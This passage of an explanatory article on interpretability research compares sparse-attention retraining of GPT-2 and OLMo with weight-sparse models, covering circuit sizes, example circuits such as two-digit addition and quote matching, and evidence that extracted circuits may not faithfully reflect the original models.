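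where g(i, j) is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. Each open gate counts as an edge. Ordinary softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a penalty on the weights alone would leave many small ones that still move information.

Training minimises the expected number of edges while keeping the prediction loss below a cap:

expected number of edges + λ · (loss − cap)

The number λ rises while the loss is above the cap and falls while it is below. Training therefore closes more gates until the loss exceeds the cap, then pushes less strongly to close them. An extra term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

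Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small and to OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Cap on the loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the cap. At the cap, GPT-2 would give the correct token about 2% less probability and OLMo about 4% less, as geometric averages.

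The percentages depend on text length. In a 64-token text, a GPT-2 head can use 2,080 cells, so 0.22% is between four and five edges per head. In a 512-token text, 0.44% is about 578 edges, or slightly more than one per position. A head that always attends to the previous token would use 3% of its cells at 64 tokens but only 0.4% at 512.

The gates also let a head switch off without an attention sink, because closing a gate doesn't increase the other weights. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token nearly vanished in the later layers.

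A blank cell on one of these maps guarantees that no value moves between the two positions, unlike a dark cell on an ordinary map. But the token at a closed gate can still matter, because its key helps determine whether the gate opens and its score stays in the softmax, where it affects the weights on the open edges.

### Smaller circuits

To find a circuit, Draye and colleagues ranked a model's components by activation patching, using a version of the prompt with a different right answer. Then they kept only as many of the highest-ranked components as they needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

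On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads, while the retrained one needed 9. These nine also have cleaner attention maps, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance, as induction heads do when a passage repeats.

Draye and colleagues also tested both models on identifying indirect objects, GPT-2 on predicting a later year, and OLMo on completing a function's documentation. The retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Part of the reduction in edges follows from the method, since a closed edge can't belong to a circuit.

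The number of heads is better evidence, but the ranking may exaggerate the size of the original circuits. It tests components one at a time, which can give misleading ranks when other heads compensate. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. They kept each head only at selected positions, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but a careful search can find a fairly small circuit in the original GPT-2 too.

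### The opposite of "large"

Draye and colleagues next looked at how attention connects features, using transcoders that can write to several later layers. Their example is the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, which both versions of GPT-2 should continue with "small". In both models, features for large size at the word "large" connect directly to the output "small". Explaining 80% of this connection took more than forty attention heads in the original model and five in the retrained one.

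The five heads work in parallel, each attending from the final quotation mark to "large". Features for quoted text mainly drive their queries, and features for both "large" and "opposite" drive their keys. The residual stream at "large" must therefore already contain information about opposites, which the column's label doesn't show. The heads' output-value parts then turn the representation of "large" into one of "small".

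This account comes from tracing effects through a simplified version of the model. Draye and colleagues do not report closing the five edges to check whether "small" disappeared. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. The same error could produce a result like the five parallel heads that turn "large" straight into "small".

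### Two-digit addition

The clearest attention maps come from a small experiment with four-layer models that have one head per layer and add two-digit numbers. Draye and colleagues trained one model with ordinary attention and one with a fixed penalty on open edges. Both could add correctly, but the ordinary model spread its attention over many positions.

In the sparse model's first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits it has to add. In the second layer, it attends to the carry only if there is one. For 47 + 38, the tens digit attends to the 4 and the 3, then to the 1 carried from 7 + 8 = 15. For 42 + 31, there is no carry, so the second step doesn't occur. The closed gate can itself be informative, because the model can treat the carry as zero when a digit receives nothing.

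These maps show which digits the model brings together, but not how it adds them. They also don't show how the ordinary model adds, since it may combine the same digits differently.

### Whether the sparse model explains the original

Retraining partly reorganized GPT-2 rather than only trimming it. On the indirect-object and year tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. Two random sets of 30 heads out of 144 would share about 21%. Individual edges overlapped by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads.

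Draye and colleagues expected this, since they want training to reorganise the computation. Barez and colleagues suggest that many of the original attention patterns may be redundant noise. But the result shows only that a retrained model can work without them, and the original model may still depend on them.

The retrained model is therefore best treated as a different model that behaves similarly on ordinary text. The retrained OLMo also stayed close to the original on several benchmarks, but trained models can agree on familiar inputs and still differ on new ones, as with sorting. A stronger test would be to predict an unusual mistake from a sparse circuit and then look for it in the original model. Someone who planned to use the retrained model instead of the original wouldn't need the two mechanisms to match.

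The short training texts add to the uncertainty. The original GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, but the cap on the loss applied only to 64-token texts. An ability that depends on more distant text could disappear without raising that loss. For example, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the 50th token with the 500th, which isn't possible in such short texts.

There is some evidence that the method works on longer texts. Draye and colleagues retrained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, leaving about 0.4% of its edges open. On two tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text, it scored 0.919 and 0.922, while a version with ordinary attention scored 0.918 and 0.925. They call these results preliminary, and retrieving one fact may need very few edges.

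### Sparse weights from the start

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a bracket-counting circuit to predict errors on long lists, make the weights sparse instead of the attention patterns. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

| | Sparse attention | Sparse weights |
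|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A trained language model | A new model |
| What becomes sparse | Edges between positions, chosen for each input | Weights, the same for every input |
| Circuits | 5.4–97 times fewer edges | About 16 times fewer edges |
| Cost | Loss rises by 0.02–0.04 | 100–1,000 times the computing of an ordinary model of similar ability |

The edge counts aren't comparable because Draye and colleagues define an edge as a link between two positions in a text, while Gao and colleagues define it as a single nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues' circuits therefore explain the computation in much more detail.

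One of their circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. An early MLP computes two numbers at the opening mark, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other which kind. A later head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its kind. The attention map would look the same for both kinds of mark, but the circuit shows how the model distinguishes them.

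Sparser weights also make the model worse at predicting text. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't kept circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that models with sparse weights will ever match the most capable models.

They therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated this change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments test a link to the original model more directly than the overlap between heads does, but only for two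 features.

Sparse training may make individual weights easier to understand too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found readable explanations for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that strongly affect predictions, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

The method for extracting circuits is less reliable. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then checked whether these circuits match what the models do. In one model, a head attended strongly to a person's name to choose between "he" and "she". The extracted circuit lost this pattern, and the same head attended evenly to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

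Drori also tested prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The extraction used only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the 77 extracted circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they must have used the wrong rule.

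These failures concern how the circuits were extracted, not the sparse training. Drori set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. But in Drori's models, using averages produced circuits of about 100 nodes even for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name.
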